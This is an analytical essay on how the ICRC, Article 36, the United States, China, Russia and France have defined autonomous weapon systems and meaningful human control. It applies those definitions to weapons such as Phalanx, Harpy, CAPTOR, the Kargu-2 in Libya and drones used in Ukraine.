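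The ICRC took this approach to the first CCW expert meeting on the subject, in May 2014. It told governments that its scope was "deliberately broad" and that existing technology could also raise legal and ethical concerns. It asked whether armed forces could do the same jobs while keeping direct human control over selecting and attacking targets, for instance by remote operation. If they could, autonomy in those functions might usually be unnecessary. Human control over targeting and attack decisions was the main common ground among the delegations, according to *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, a report by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

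In April 2016 the ICRC set out three options for states. They could strengthen their national legal reviews of new weapons. They could define "lethal autonomous weapon systems" as the problematic weapons and set limits on those. Or they could work out how much human control the law and ethics require, and derive limits from that. The ICRC favoured the third option, alongside better legal reviews, and thought it might lead to the same limits as the second. This preference fits the rest of its approach, because a rule about human control can apply to both simple and sophisticated weapons.

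### What weapons already in service taught

If the definition covers weapons that armed forces have used for decades, experience with those weapons should show what makes autonomy tolerable. The March 2016 meeting of 20 states and 14 experts in Versoix, near Geneva, focused on that experience. The table describes five of the weapons that the participants or the ICRC discussed.

| Weapon | Task and targets | Area | Time | Supervision |
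|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RAM, a land-based relative of Phalanx | shoots down rockets, shells and mortar rounds | zones around a base | limited periods | commander can switch it off |
| Trophy, active protection for tanks | stops munitions about to hit the vehicle | close to the vehicle, which moves | one operation, such as a journey | people can switch it off |
| Sentry Tech, a border gun | guards a site against people | fixed site | fires only on command | operator orders each attack |
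| Harpy, a loitering munition | destroys radars that match stored signatures | wide area, set before launch | loitering time, set before launch | none needed after launch |
| CAPTOR, a sea mine that fires a torpedo | attacks submarines that match stored signatures | anchored to one spot | possibly weeks or longer | no communication once in place |

Sentry Tech falls outside the definition because a person orders each attack. The other four weapons can all select and attack targets on their own, but they raise very different concerns. C-RAM operates under almost every limit. It has one task, attacks objects, and defends a fixed place for limited periods under a commander's supervision. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and its bullets self-destruct if they miss. CAPTOR has no supervision and may wait for a long time, so its risk depends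 almost entirely on its fixed position and the quality of its library of submarine sounds. Harpy covers a wide area and needs no human help after launch, so the main limits on its risk are its narrow type of target and its restricted flight.

The limits seem to compensate for one another to some extent. A designer who gives up supervision can restrict the targets or shorten the operating time. The ICRC concluded that a weapon's technical features and the limits on its use together determine how predictable its effects are. It warned that this predictability may disappear when armed forces use such weapons for more complex tasks or in more changeable surroundings. Nobody can judge a weapon's legality from its functions alone, as Schuller also argued.

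The evidence that the limits work is encouraging, but it comes from presentations to a closed meeting, some of them by people close to the armed forces that use the weapons. A speaker from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that C-RAM had defended people and property in hundreds of attacks since 2005, and participants heard that there had been no incidents of collateral damage in 11 years. Another speaker knew of no civilian casualties from Trophy, which had been in operational use for five years.

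Other systems had worse records. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats. The Patriot air-defence system had apparently hit its own side twice in 13 engagements during one period of operations. So serious mistakes can happen even when the task is narrow, the crew is trained and the targets are as distinctive as missiles.

Supervision looked like the least certain of the limits. Participants asked whether a person could realistically intervene at the speed of these weapons, and a speaker replied that C-RAM operates only for limited periods. Limiting those periods may be a good safeguard, but it doesn't show that a person could intervene in time. A commander who turns the gun off after a bad shot can prevent another, but the first may already have done serious harm.

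Sentry guns showed how small the step to autonomy can be. Participants said that human operators decided remotely when to fire the Israeli and South Korean guns then in use. But the South Korean maker of the Super aEgis advertised an autonomous firing mode, and the ICRC noted that a software change might be enough to let such a gun attack on its own. A treaty that classified guns by how people currently operate them would not account for this possibility, and an inspector could not detect it by examining the hardware.

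The labels were no more settled than in 2012. The speaker from the Joint Chiefs called C-RAM "semi-autonomous", the ICRC placed it among weapons that select and attack without further intervention, and other participants preferred "highly automated". They largely agreed on what the gun does. The most productive suggestion in the session was probably one participant's proposal to set the definitions aside and study which restrictions made such weapons lawful to use.

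### A wider survey

SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, tried to give the discussion a broader factual basis. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) used a sample made up of military research projects in the ten largest arms-producing countries and China, and a catalogue of weapons and unarmed military robots. It also drew on expert interviews and a literature review. The researchers described the catalogue as non-comprehensive, so a type of weapon missing from it may still exist.

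The findings largely agree with what the ICRC had heard. Most weapons that could acquire and engage targets autonomously were defensive. They worked under human supervision, and their users intended them to fire autonomously only when people would have too little time to respond. They relied on automatic target recognition, which dates from the 1970s and whose performance dropped quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Machine learning in weapons was still experimental in 2017. The technology's age supports the ICRC's refusal to tie its definition to advanced AI.

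Boulanin and Verbruggen found that loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to acquire and engage targets autonomously, but the ICRC had also included some missiles and torpedoes, which travel to an area and then use their own sensors to find a specific target. The difference probably reflects the two senses of "select" more than any disagreement over facts. If a crew sends a missile to a small area that contains one ship, it is natural to say that the crew selected the ship, but much less so if the area is large and the missile picks one of several ships. Neither definition specifies how large the area has to be, so counts of autonomous weapons can differ a good deal even when they cover the same weapons.

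Boulanin and Verbruggen advised the GGE to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of a general category of autonomous weapons, and to stop concentrating on "full" autonomy. Both recommendations match the ICRC's approach, but Boulanin and Verbruggen also wanted governments to look beyond targeting, at software that processes intelligence and at weapons that cooperate in swarms. This is a reasonable criticism of the ICRC's focus on critical functions. The ICRC's definition is built around the final steps of an attack, selecting and attacking targets, so it leaves out software that sifts intelligence, even though that software may influence which building a commander attacks. Governments concerned about such software will need another rule.

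### Mines and defensive guns

The most common complaint about the ICRC's definition, "selecting and attacking", was that it was too broad. Some participants in 2016 objected to it, particularly as a basis for regulation, because it includes weapons that states regard as lawful. Read literally, it covers both landmines and Phalanx, and few governments want to ban a weapon that is their ships' last defence. The 2012 US directive had avoided part of this problem by excluding mines.

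The ICRC answered that including a weapon in the definition means only that it should be studied, and that some of the included weapons may raise no legal problem at all. One participant argued that starting with a broad definition lets analysts compare existing weapons and work out which features determine whether they comply with IHL. If C-RAM were excluded, for example, analysts would learn little about the value of limiting a weapon's targets to incoming shells.

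The ways of narrowing the definition also have problems. To leave out "highly automated" weapons, governments would need a clear line between automated and autonomous, and all three speakers in Hagström's session had agreed that there is none. Leaving out defensive weapons fails legally because IHL treats defensive and offensive attacks alike. An exemption for mines would be easier to write, but it would be odd, because the harm they have done to civilians is some of the best evidence of what happens when a weapon attacks whatever fits a crude profile, with no time limit and nobody watching.

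This reply is convincing for a discussion paper but less so for a treaty, which contains both the definition and the obligations. A navy has reason to fear that a weapon covered by the definition today will be prohibited later. One participant argued in 2016 that states would need a narrower definition before they could agree to regulate. The worry has lasted, and China was still raising the case of passively triggered weapons in 2026. The ICRC's broad definition can work in a treaty only if the treaty adds a test that separates Phalanx from the weapons people want to forbid.

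### Whether a machine can select lawfully

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who has long studied how people work with machines, thought the verdict was already clear for human targets. In her briefing for the CCW expert meeting of April 2016, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016), she accepted that autonomy is best defined through the critical functions. She considered selection the key function because it requires telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. She limited her definition to weapons that select and engage people, or things with people in them. It excludes defences that react to unambiguous signals from an unmanned device, so it avoids the complaint about guns that shoot at missiles.

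Suchman argued that a soldier ordered to attack only combatants must still judge, on the spot, whether the person ahead is one. The law relies on this ability, which armed forces call situational awareness, but does not spell out how to exercise it. A machine's designers, she argued, must specify unambiguously when it should act. They cannot do this for distinction, because IHL does not define a civilian in a way that could be turned into a recognition algorithm. Additional Protocol I essentially defines civilians as people who are not combatants. A sensor may detect a human body, but many fighters wear no uniform, and a wounded or surrendering soldier is no longer a lawful target. Suchman concluded that lethal autonomous weapons violate IHL and that states should prohibit them.

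Suchman also doubted that testing could resolve the problems with such weapons. She borrowed a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas drew in the 1980s debate over American missile defence plans. Engineers can test whether software meets its specification, but simulation can never establish whether the specification fits the conditions of a real war, particularly when the enemy is trying hard to be unpredictable.

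One reply is that the machine does not have to make the legal judgement. The duties fall on people, and a commander can sometimes arrange matters so that anything the weapon can strike will be a lawful target. An anti-submarine mine can be lawful for this reason, even though it cannot apply the law. Schuller's predictability test rests on the same idea. The reply is strong for radars and submarines but much weaker for people, because a soldier can surrender between the launch and the strike and still look much the same to a heat sensor. Suchman also anticipated the suggestion that in some places the presence of a human body could be enough to identify a target, and answered that the boundaries of combat zones were becoming more fluid.

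The other reply is technical, and it has become stronger since 2016. Suchman argued from the need for explicit rules and saw no evidence of progress towards situational awareness in machines. Designers now train models on examples instead of writing down what a civilian looks like, so the lack of a legal definition no longer shows that algorithms can't tell civilians from combatants. Suchman anticipated this objection and argued that learning algorithms still depend on data in specified formats, but this is a much weaker barrier for models that work with ordinary images and language. Her point about testing has held up better. A model that recognises surrender in test images may fail when fighters fake it, or in a war unlike the ones in its training data.

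In practice the ICRC's position was close to Suchman's. In its paper for the March 2016 meeting, the ICRC seriously doubted that autonomous weapons could obey the law outside very narrow tasks and very simple surroundings, at least with the technology then foreseeable. But it treated this as a finding about particular weapons and uses, which better technology might change, while Suchman thought the problem was probably unsolvable. By 2018 the ICRC was giving more weight to an objection that does not depend on technology. It told the GGE that ethical concerns about human agency, moral responsibility and dignity might rule out autonomous weapons that target people, even if such weapons could one day tell a combatant from a civilian.

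## 2017 to 2021: rival definitions and the role of the user

When the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) first met in November 2017, it had no definition of the weapons it was supposed to discuss. Some delegations wanted to agree on one first, while others thought the talks could proceed without one. By April 2018, delegations were also arguing about whether such weapons already existed, whether a weapon with a stop button could count as one, and whether such weapons had to be able to learn, according to the GGE's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018).

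In line with the ICRC's approach, delegations observed that a "semi-autonomous" machine can have highly autonomous critical functions, while a highly autonomous machine can have no autonomy in those functions. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) added that it would be difficult to set a general threshold of autonomy using technical criteria alone. There was still no shared definition. The United States, China, Russia and France each set the threshold differently, and campaigners wanted the definition to start from the human instead of the machine.

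### The American test: what people rely on the weapon to do

The United States saw no need for the group to adopt a definition. Its working paper for the first session, *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), pointed out that a legal definition normally fixes the scope of a particular rule, and governments had not decided to write such a rule. As a guide, the paper offered the definitions in Directive 3000.09, which depend on who selects and engages the target.

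Those are the ICRC's two functions, but the United States had its own reason for choosing them. It considered it most important that people "can rely on the weapon systems to select and engage targets". People who rely on a weapon to select targets need to know more about it beforehand. A gunner who has looked at a truck and decided to hit it needs a gun that shoots straight, but an officer who launches version 4 of the radar-hunting munition also needs to know how often it mistakes something else for a radar. Engineers affect that error rate when they write the software, so the United States suggested in a companion paper that designers might have to consider the law of war while programming the weapon.

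The United States refused to define the weapons by levels of autonomy or types of machine reasoning, because it expected new technology to soon make such categories obsolete. China had wanted nearly the opposite in December 2016, when *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* to the treaty's review conference put levels of autonomy first among the issues that a definition should settle.

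The American officials compared a weapon's software to a rocket's fuel, because the law regulates how people use a rocket, not whether its fuel is solid or liquid. The comparison works well for deciding which weapons to discuss, but less well for deciding which are safe to use. A commander can foresee what a rocket will hit without knowing its fuel, but the type of software may greatly affect how predictable a weapon is. The ICRC (2021) later warned that machine learning makes it extremely difficult for people to predict and explain how a weapon functions, regardless of its environment.

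In a statement to the GGE in September 2020, the United States (2020) illustrated its test with a missile that can recognise, select and attack enemy tanks. Under the American definitions, the missile is semi-autonomous if the operator identifies a particular tank and fires the missile at it. The missile is autonomous if the operator has not identified any tank and fires it to loiter over an area and attack tanks that it finds there.

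The missile is technically identical in both scenarios, but the operator relies on it for different tasks. In the first, the operator has already judged that this tank, at this moment, is a lawful target, and relies on the missile only to reach it. In the second, the operator also relies on the missile to find tanks, tell them from tractors and pick one. The operator therefore has to judge in advance what else in the area might look like a tank and who might be near one.

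The United States used this example to ask whether delegations that called autonomous weapons inherently unpredictable were objecting to the weapons or to assumptions about their use. The question is fair, and it counts against a rule that bans hardware. But it also weakens the American case against new international standards, which rests partly on the claim that new technology will make them outdated. A limit on how long a missile may loiter over a town governs how the missile is used, so it would still make sense if the missile's algorithm changed.

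The two scenarios can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the operator watches three tanks drive into a wood and fires the missile at the wood. The missile is semi-autonomous because the operator has selected a specific group, but it may find a fourth tank that nobody has seen. The directive's rule for fire-and-forget missiles would classify the missile by the crew's procedures, so the classification would depend on probabilities that an outsider cannot easily check.

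By 2024 the United States still held to its test but was less comfortable working without an agreed definition. It acknowledged that governments disagreed about what the talks should produce because they had not agreed on what the weapons were.

### China's five conditions

China proposed a much narrower category in April 2018. A lethal autonomous weapon system would need five essential features, which *China's position on autonomous weapons* lists in this order:

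- Lethality: it carries a large enough charge to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out a task.
- Impossibility of termination: once somebody has started it, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate effects: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
- Evolution: it learns on its own by interacting with its surroundings, and expands its abilities.

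A weapon has to meet all five conditions, and it is hard to find one that does. Phalanx in automatic mode is lethal but fails the other four, because its crew watches it and can switch it off, it fires only at what its computer classifies as a threat, and it does not learn. Version 5 of the munition, which has no radio link, meets more of the conditions, because nobody takes part after launch or can recall it. It still falls short, because it attacks only what fits its target profile and its abilities do not change during the flight.

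An ordinary anti-personnel mine probably comes closest to meeting the definition. It can kill, nobody controls it once it is in the ground, it has no off switch, and it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. It falls outside the definition because it can't learn.

The conditions also work badly together. IHL already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, the fourth condition, so a ban limited to such weapons would add little to the law. Armed forces have little reason to buy a weapon that cannot be stopped, the third condition. A manufacturer could take a weapon out of the category by adding a stop command, even one that no operator would have time to use. The legal and security analysis site Lawfare described the definition as very narrow, with many exclusions.

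Days after submitting the paper, China called for a new protocol to ban fully autonomous lethal weapons. It told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) that it supported a ban on their use, but not on their development or production. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) points out that on the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms. The two actions are consistent under the five conditions, since a swarm that its operators can call back would not be a lethal autonomous weapon system.

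The list is more useful as a description of weapons nobody should have than as a way to decide which weapons to discuss. China moved toward the first use in 2022, when it applied much the same features to a category of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and left the general definition open.

### Russia and France: future weapons and existing ones

Russia also wanted to exclude existing weapons, and explained why more openly. *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018) maintained that no lethal autonomous weapon systems were yet in operation and that the group should discuss only future ones with advanced artificial intelligence. It opposed defining these systems by target identification and the command to strike, because highly automated weapons already in service would then qualify.

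Russia thought that singling out these functions in a definition would signal a wish to reserve them for people, although machines may perform them better in some conditions. It added that a machine performs them only because a person has set them through algorithms. The ICRC had tried to address the first concern in 2016 by saying that its definition set the scope for discussion and was not a prohibition. Russia's reaction suggests that this did little to reassure it in a forum where many participants were openly seeking a ban.

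Russia's defence ministry used a working definition that covers unmanned equipment "that is not a munition" and that performs military or support tasks autonomously, by remote control or by a combination of the two. Oddly, this would exclude all five versions of the radar-hunting drone, even the one that nobody can recall, because they are munitions, but include the Reaper, whose crew chooses every target. The ministry may have found the term convenient for sorting equipment, but it is almost no help in determining who decides to use force.

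France's *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021) separated "fully" from "partially" autonomous lethal weapons. Fully autonomous weapons act without any human supervision or link to a chain of command, by setting their own objectives or by changing their programme or mission without human validation. Partially autonomous weapons can make their own decisions in critical functions such as identification, classification and engagement, within a framework that commanders have set. States would commit never to develop, acquire or use fully autonomous weapons, and would regulate partially autonomous ones.

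The French proposal thus uses both a whole-weapon label and the critical functions. Supporters of the ban would give up little, for the same reason that Britain gave up little when it promised earlier not to build machines that understand intent. The clause about a weapon that changes its own programme is more substantial, because software can revise its target profile during a mission without being anywhere near self-aware. The proposal would affect existing weapons through its second category, which would probably include version 4 of the munition. But France also excluded "automated" systems without saying how to recognise one, so a government that disliked the rules could claim that its weapon was merely automated.

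The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that in April 2018 both countries, along with Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States, rejected any move to negotiate new law. By 2021 France was willing to commit to not having some weapons, though its proposal did not specify a treaty.

### Control or judgment

Article 36 (2016), the British campaign group, thought that governments should begin by describing the human role that autonomy removes, rather than focusing on the machine, because people worry about losing that role. Governments could then test any existing or future technology against the description. ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box* similarly argues that focusing on control avoids the intractable problem of separating autonomy from automation.

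The group coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It reasoned that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who merely presses a fire button when a computer indicates, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. Some human control is therefore necessary and it has to be substantial, with the word "meaningful" marking a threshold for governments to negotiate.

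The phrase "individual attacks" also matters, because IHL requires people to make legal judgements about each attack but does not say exactly how large an attack can be. One attack can include several strikes on several objects. Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would stretch the idea. If a munition could search a whole province for a month, an army might describe everything the munition destroyed as one attack and make one legal judgement at the start. The army would then have formally followed the rules, even if each strike were very different from what the commander had imagined.

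The group then proposed four elements of control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users.
- Users have accurate information about the result they want, the technology and the surroundings.
- A person makes a timely judgement, acts on it, and can intervene in time if necessary.
- Somebody is accountable, both for the particular attack and for the wider system behind it.

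In equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer operating time means less control, because the user knows less about what the weapon will encounter. This gives the phrase more content than its critics allowed, but the four elements are still matters of degree. Russia doubted that anyone could develop criteria for measuring whether control was "significant" enough. Article 36 accepted that the word was open to interpretation, but replied that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as open until governments agreed on the details.

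A more serious problem is its suggestion that governments define lethal autonomous weapon systems as weapons with elements of autonomy that lack the necessary human control. Under that definition, nobody could say whether Phalanx was such a weapon without first deciding how much control was necessary. The ICRC's 2016 definition avoided this problem by identifying the weapons first and leaving the question of necessary control for later.

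The United States preferred another phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which comes from Directive 3000.09. The US paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes a hypothetical operator who has meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon but only presses a button, by reflex, to approve whatever strikes it recommends. Such an operator exercises "little, if any, judgment".

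They also argued that giving up control can serve human intentions better. Their example was a US Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. Likewise, automating routine tasks may give an operator more time to understand the wider situation. On this view, control matters only as a means of ensuring that force does what commanders intend, and the appropriate amount of human involvement varies with the weapon, the surroundings and the function. Less involvement may be better for a gun that shoots down missiles, for example.

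The button-pressing operator is a good argument against equating control with operating a switch, but Article 36 had made the same argument two years earlier. Article 36 would say that this operator does not have *meaningful* control. Both sides would therefore object to version 3 of the munition if the person approving its choices had two seconds for each. The "select and attack" definition does not cover that version, because a human gives the final order. Identifying the problem in this case requires a standard for the human role, whatever it is called, as well as a list of machine functions.

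The aircraft example is weaker. A pilot about to fly into a hillside almost certainly wants to avoid it, so the software can easily infer the pilot's intention. A commander's intention is harder to infer when a weapon chooses a target in a populated area, because the commander might have wanted something else if they had seen what the weapon's sensors detected.

The main disagreement was over who would set the standard. The United States wanted each state to decide what was appropriate through its own reviews, and considered international standards for human-machine interaction impractical. Article 36 wanted governments to agree on necessary elements that would bind all of them. It also objected that "appropriate" depends on context, whereas "meaningful" expresses a general principle. A flexible word is sensible for a military whose weapons range from naval guns to tank missiles, but it gives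 outside critics very little basis for challenging a state that declares its own level of judgment appropriate.

Bonnie Docherty observed in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Meaningful Human Control, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2018) that virtually all states had said human control over the use of force must continue. But the terms for it varied. The group's chair listed four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns in circulation, which allowed 192 combinations, from "maintaining substantive human participation" to "preserving sufficient human judgment". The roboticist Sharkey (2018) also revived the older idea of a ladder of levels in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, proposing levels of human control adapted from research on how people work with machines.

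### The guiding principles of 2019

In November 2019 the treaty's parties adopted eleven guiding principles, most of which the GGE had drafted the year before. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to these weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and the weapons must operate within a responsible human chain of command. States must review the legality of new weapons, assess and reduce risks, and consider safeguards against hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. They should also consider how the technology might help people comply with the law, avoid describing it as if it were human, and not hamper peaceful uses of autonomy. The last principle is that the CCW is an appropriate forum for discussing these weapons.

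In 2019 the parties added a principle that "human-machine interaction" can take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life and should ensure compliance with international law. The phrase avoids a choice between "control" and "judgment". None of the eleven principles defines an autonomous weapon or requires a person to select the target.

Governments used the principles to support different positions. France cited those on responsibility, interaction and accountability as reasons to renounce fully autonomous weapons. The United States cited the principle against humanising machines to argue that a smart weapon, like a dumb one, cannot break the law, and that people stay responsible for both. These uses are compatible, but they show that the principles had settled little about which weapons governments would have to give up.

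### Target profiles and the ICRC's definition of 2021

Article 36, the group that had proposed meaningful human control, published a better way of describing the weapons in August 2019. Its discussion paper *Target profiles*, by Richard Moyes, divided weapons into two broad kinds. With an ordinary shell or bomb, a person decides to apply force at a certain place and time because the target is there. With the other kind, a person decides what sort of thing to strike, and the weapon's sensors determine where and when. Moyes called this applying force to a "what".

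A weapon of the second kind needs a target profile, a pattern of sensor data that stands in for the target. The profile may be a weight, a heat shape, the sound of a ship's engine or the signal from a radar, and it never matches the target perfectly. An anti-personnel mine intended for soldiers might explode under anything that presses on it with more than ten kilograms, which includes many other people and things. An anti-vehicle mine's threshold of 150 kilograms excludes more of them but still does not distinguish an army truck from a school bus.

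A weapon that selects targets by profile may strike things that fit the profile but that the commander does not want to hit, and it will miss intended targets that do not fit. Making the profile stricter usually reduces mistaken strikes but increases misses. The commander can also reduce mistaken strikes without changing the software, by using the weapon only at places and times where everything that fits the profile is an intended target. Such limits can compensate for a crude profile. A profile based on engine heat, for example, would be dangerous on a motorway but might be acceptable in an area containing only enemy armour.

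The ICRC built its new definition on this idea. Its position of 12 May 2021, which also called for new binding rules, kept the core of the 2016 wording, that autonomous weapon systems "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The ICRC explained that after a person activates or launches such a weapon, the weapon itself triggers a strike in response to information from its sensors and on the basis of a generalised target profile. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The officers who launch version 4 of the munition are in this position.

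The 2016 definition described only what the machine does. The 2021 version adds what the user no longer decides, and makes the test whether a person chooses the specific target. This largely removes the confusion over "select". Under this test, the crew that fires a missile at the only ship in a patch of sea chose the target if they had found that ship and sent the missile after it, but not if they fired because enemy ships were likely to be in the area. The test gives the same results as the American one for the tank-seeking missile. The ICRC noted that a change of doctrine alone could turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one.

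Under the new test, a gun like Phalanx is autonomous because no sailor chooses the particular missile it shoots at. Whether the gun reasons is irrelevant, so the test also rules out an argument the United Kingdom made in 2018, that such a gun detects targets that fit its controller's parameters but does not select them by reasoning of its own (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

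Sari objects that selection is never fully automated, because people choose the category of target before the weapon finds a member of it. He wants definitions to focus on how the operator and the system divide the work. The ICRC's explanation already does much of this, since it leaves the general target profile to people and places the autonomy in the step from that profile to a particular object. It also fits mines better than the word "select" does, because a mine triggers itself but, as Sari points out, only reacts and does not compare candidates.

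The table applies the five positions to the same weapons. "Outside" means the weapon is not in the category the government or organisation wanted to discuss. The last weapon is hypothetical.

| Weapon | United States | China, 2018 | Russia, 2018 | France, 2021 | ICRC, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a tank the operator chose | semi-autonomous | outside | outside | probably outside | outside |
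| Same missile, loitering to find tanks | autonomous | outside | probably outside | partially autonomous | autonomous |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | autonomous, with human supervision | outside | outside | partially autonomous or merely automated | autonomous |
| Anti-personnel mine | outside the directive | outside | outside | probably outside | crude autonomous weapon |
| Weapon that rewrites its own target profile | autonomous | outside unless it meets all five conditions | possibly inside | fully autonomous | autonomous |

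The last row shows the kind of weapon the more futuristic definitions were meant to cover. Germany, for instance, had wanted to discuss systems that reason about a changing situation without reference to pre-defined goals. Moyes read this as a concern with weapons that create their own target profiles. He thought this was an unsatisfactory starting point for the discussion, but that it made sense to draw one regulatory line at such weapons because users cannot foresee what they will strike.

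The United States and the ICRC agreed on most of the classifications but not on what they imply. American officials argued in 2018 that when a missile "selects" a target that people have programmed into it, it is carrying out its users' intentions, often more accurately than a weapon without sensors could. In their view, nobody has delegated a decision to the machine. The ICRC thought that autonomous weapons replace human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. It also rejected the claim of greater precision, arguing that users know less about what they will hit, and when and where.

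Part of the dispute is over the word "precision". An artillery shell that looks for a tank's heat signature may well hit tanks more reliably, and fewer other things, than an ordinary shell fired at the same field, but the person who fires it still knows less about which vehicle it will destroy. The ICRC was right that the fair comparison is between people using different weapons, not between people and machines. But it went too far in saying that autonomous weapons always make it harder to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack. On a ship under missile attack, a gunner aiming by hand would be slower and less accurate than Phalanx, and nobody would be safer because he chose each target himself.

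The American argument that the weapon only carries out its users' intentions is much stronger when the target is a radar than when it is a person, because a person can surrender at any moment. Nobody can lawfully intend to kill a particular person without knowing what that person is doing.

The test becomes uncertain again when a human approves the machine's choice. A sentry gun that picks out people but needs a guard to authorise each shot is not an autonomous weapon under the definition, but it is less clear whether the guard *chooses* the specific target. A guard who studies the camera image and sometimes refuses to authorise a shot probably does, but one who approves every alert by reflex is hard to distinguish from the operator in the American example.

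## Since 2020: weapons and targeting software that test the line

In 2018, American officials described a hypothetical operator who approves every strike by reflex. Armed forces have since begun to use software that draws up target lists for people to approve, and drones that finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots. The ICRC's definition classifies the drones fairly well, as long as somebody knows which mode they were in. It doesn't cover the target lists, which now cause at least as much concern.

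### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM, can operate autonomously or manually, according to KPBS (2021). In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used drones of this kind a year earlier against the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. In a passage reproduced in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters, and it named the Kargu-2 as an example of the lethal autonomous weapon systems involved. Their users had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link to an operator, which the panel called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

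Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* described the UN panel's report as the first from the UN to note the use of autonomous weapons. But the panel attributed the attacks to unmanned combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons, so a reader cannot tell which of them hit whom. It also used the phrase "remotely engaged", which is odd for a weapon that nobody was controlling. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the panel had reported a possible use and did not say for certain that such systems killed anyone. The drone attack took up only a brief passage in the 548-page document, according to a New York Times article held in the AI Incident Database. STM, the drone's maker, denied that it could strike autonomously, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported. The panel reported that the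 Kargu-2 was present in the fighting, but autonomous attacks by it remain an allegation.

A missing data link also would not prove that the drone chose its own target, because a missile that an operator has locked on to one truck needs no link after launch either. The important word in the panel's phrase is "find", because it implies that the drone searched for a target.

If the Kargu-2 chose its own targets, it was an autonomous weapon under both the ICRC's definition and the Pentagon's, and those definitions cover what alarmed the campaigners. IHL allows attacks on soldiers who are retreating but not on those who are surrendering, so a drone that finds its own targets among fleeing men would have to be able to tell the two apart or be used only where no one could be surrendering. If an operator marked each target, the drone was an ordinary guided weapon. The definitions therefore draw the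 line in a sensible place, but the evidence needed to apply them is hard to get. The wreckage looks the same in either case, and the army that holds the settings and mission logs has good reason to keep them secret.

### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

Most attack drones in Ukraine need several people to operate them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, counts three to six for one small drone to hit one target, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to engage. The drone also needs a radio link, which the enemy jams. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, argued in War on the Rocks that this jamming had made AI-enabled weapons necessary.

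The common remedy is to automate the end of the flight. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine. On a drone with these aids, the operator can find a vehicle on the video feed and mark it. Software then tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails in the last few hundred metres.

Under the ICRC's definition this drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the specific vehicle. The United States would call it semi-autonomous for the same reason, and the wording that governments agreed in September 2026 also has an exclusion for specific targets. These classifications seem right, because the operator looked at the vehicle seconds before impact, which leaves the situation little time to change. The operator also knows far more about the vehicle than the officers who launch version 4 of the radar-hunting munition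 know about any radar.

Once the link is lost, though, nobody can call off the dive if the vehicle's crew climb out with their hands up. This is also the most troubling feature of version 5 of the munition, but there it lasts forty minutes rather than a few seconds. The drone's classification also depends on what the software does when it loses sight of the vehicle behind a row of trees. If it breaks off, or resumes only when it can match the same vehicle, the operator has still chosen the target. If its designers let it attack the next vehicle of the same type, the drone has selected a target, and a small change in the tracking code has moved it across the line.

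Ukraine has openly crossed the line at least once. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that in 2024 a swarm of ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said of the area selected for the attack. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but if it is accurate, every definition based on who selects the target would cover these drones, because a person chose only the field and the drones chose the targets within it.

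Castellanos-Jankiewicz also attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to autonomous weapons. To classify that attack, an investigator would need to know whether an operator had marked the target before the drone struck.

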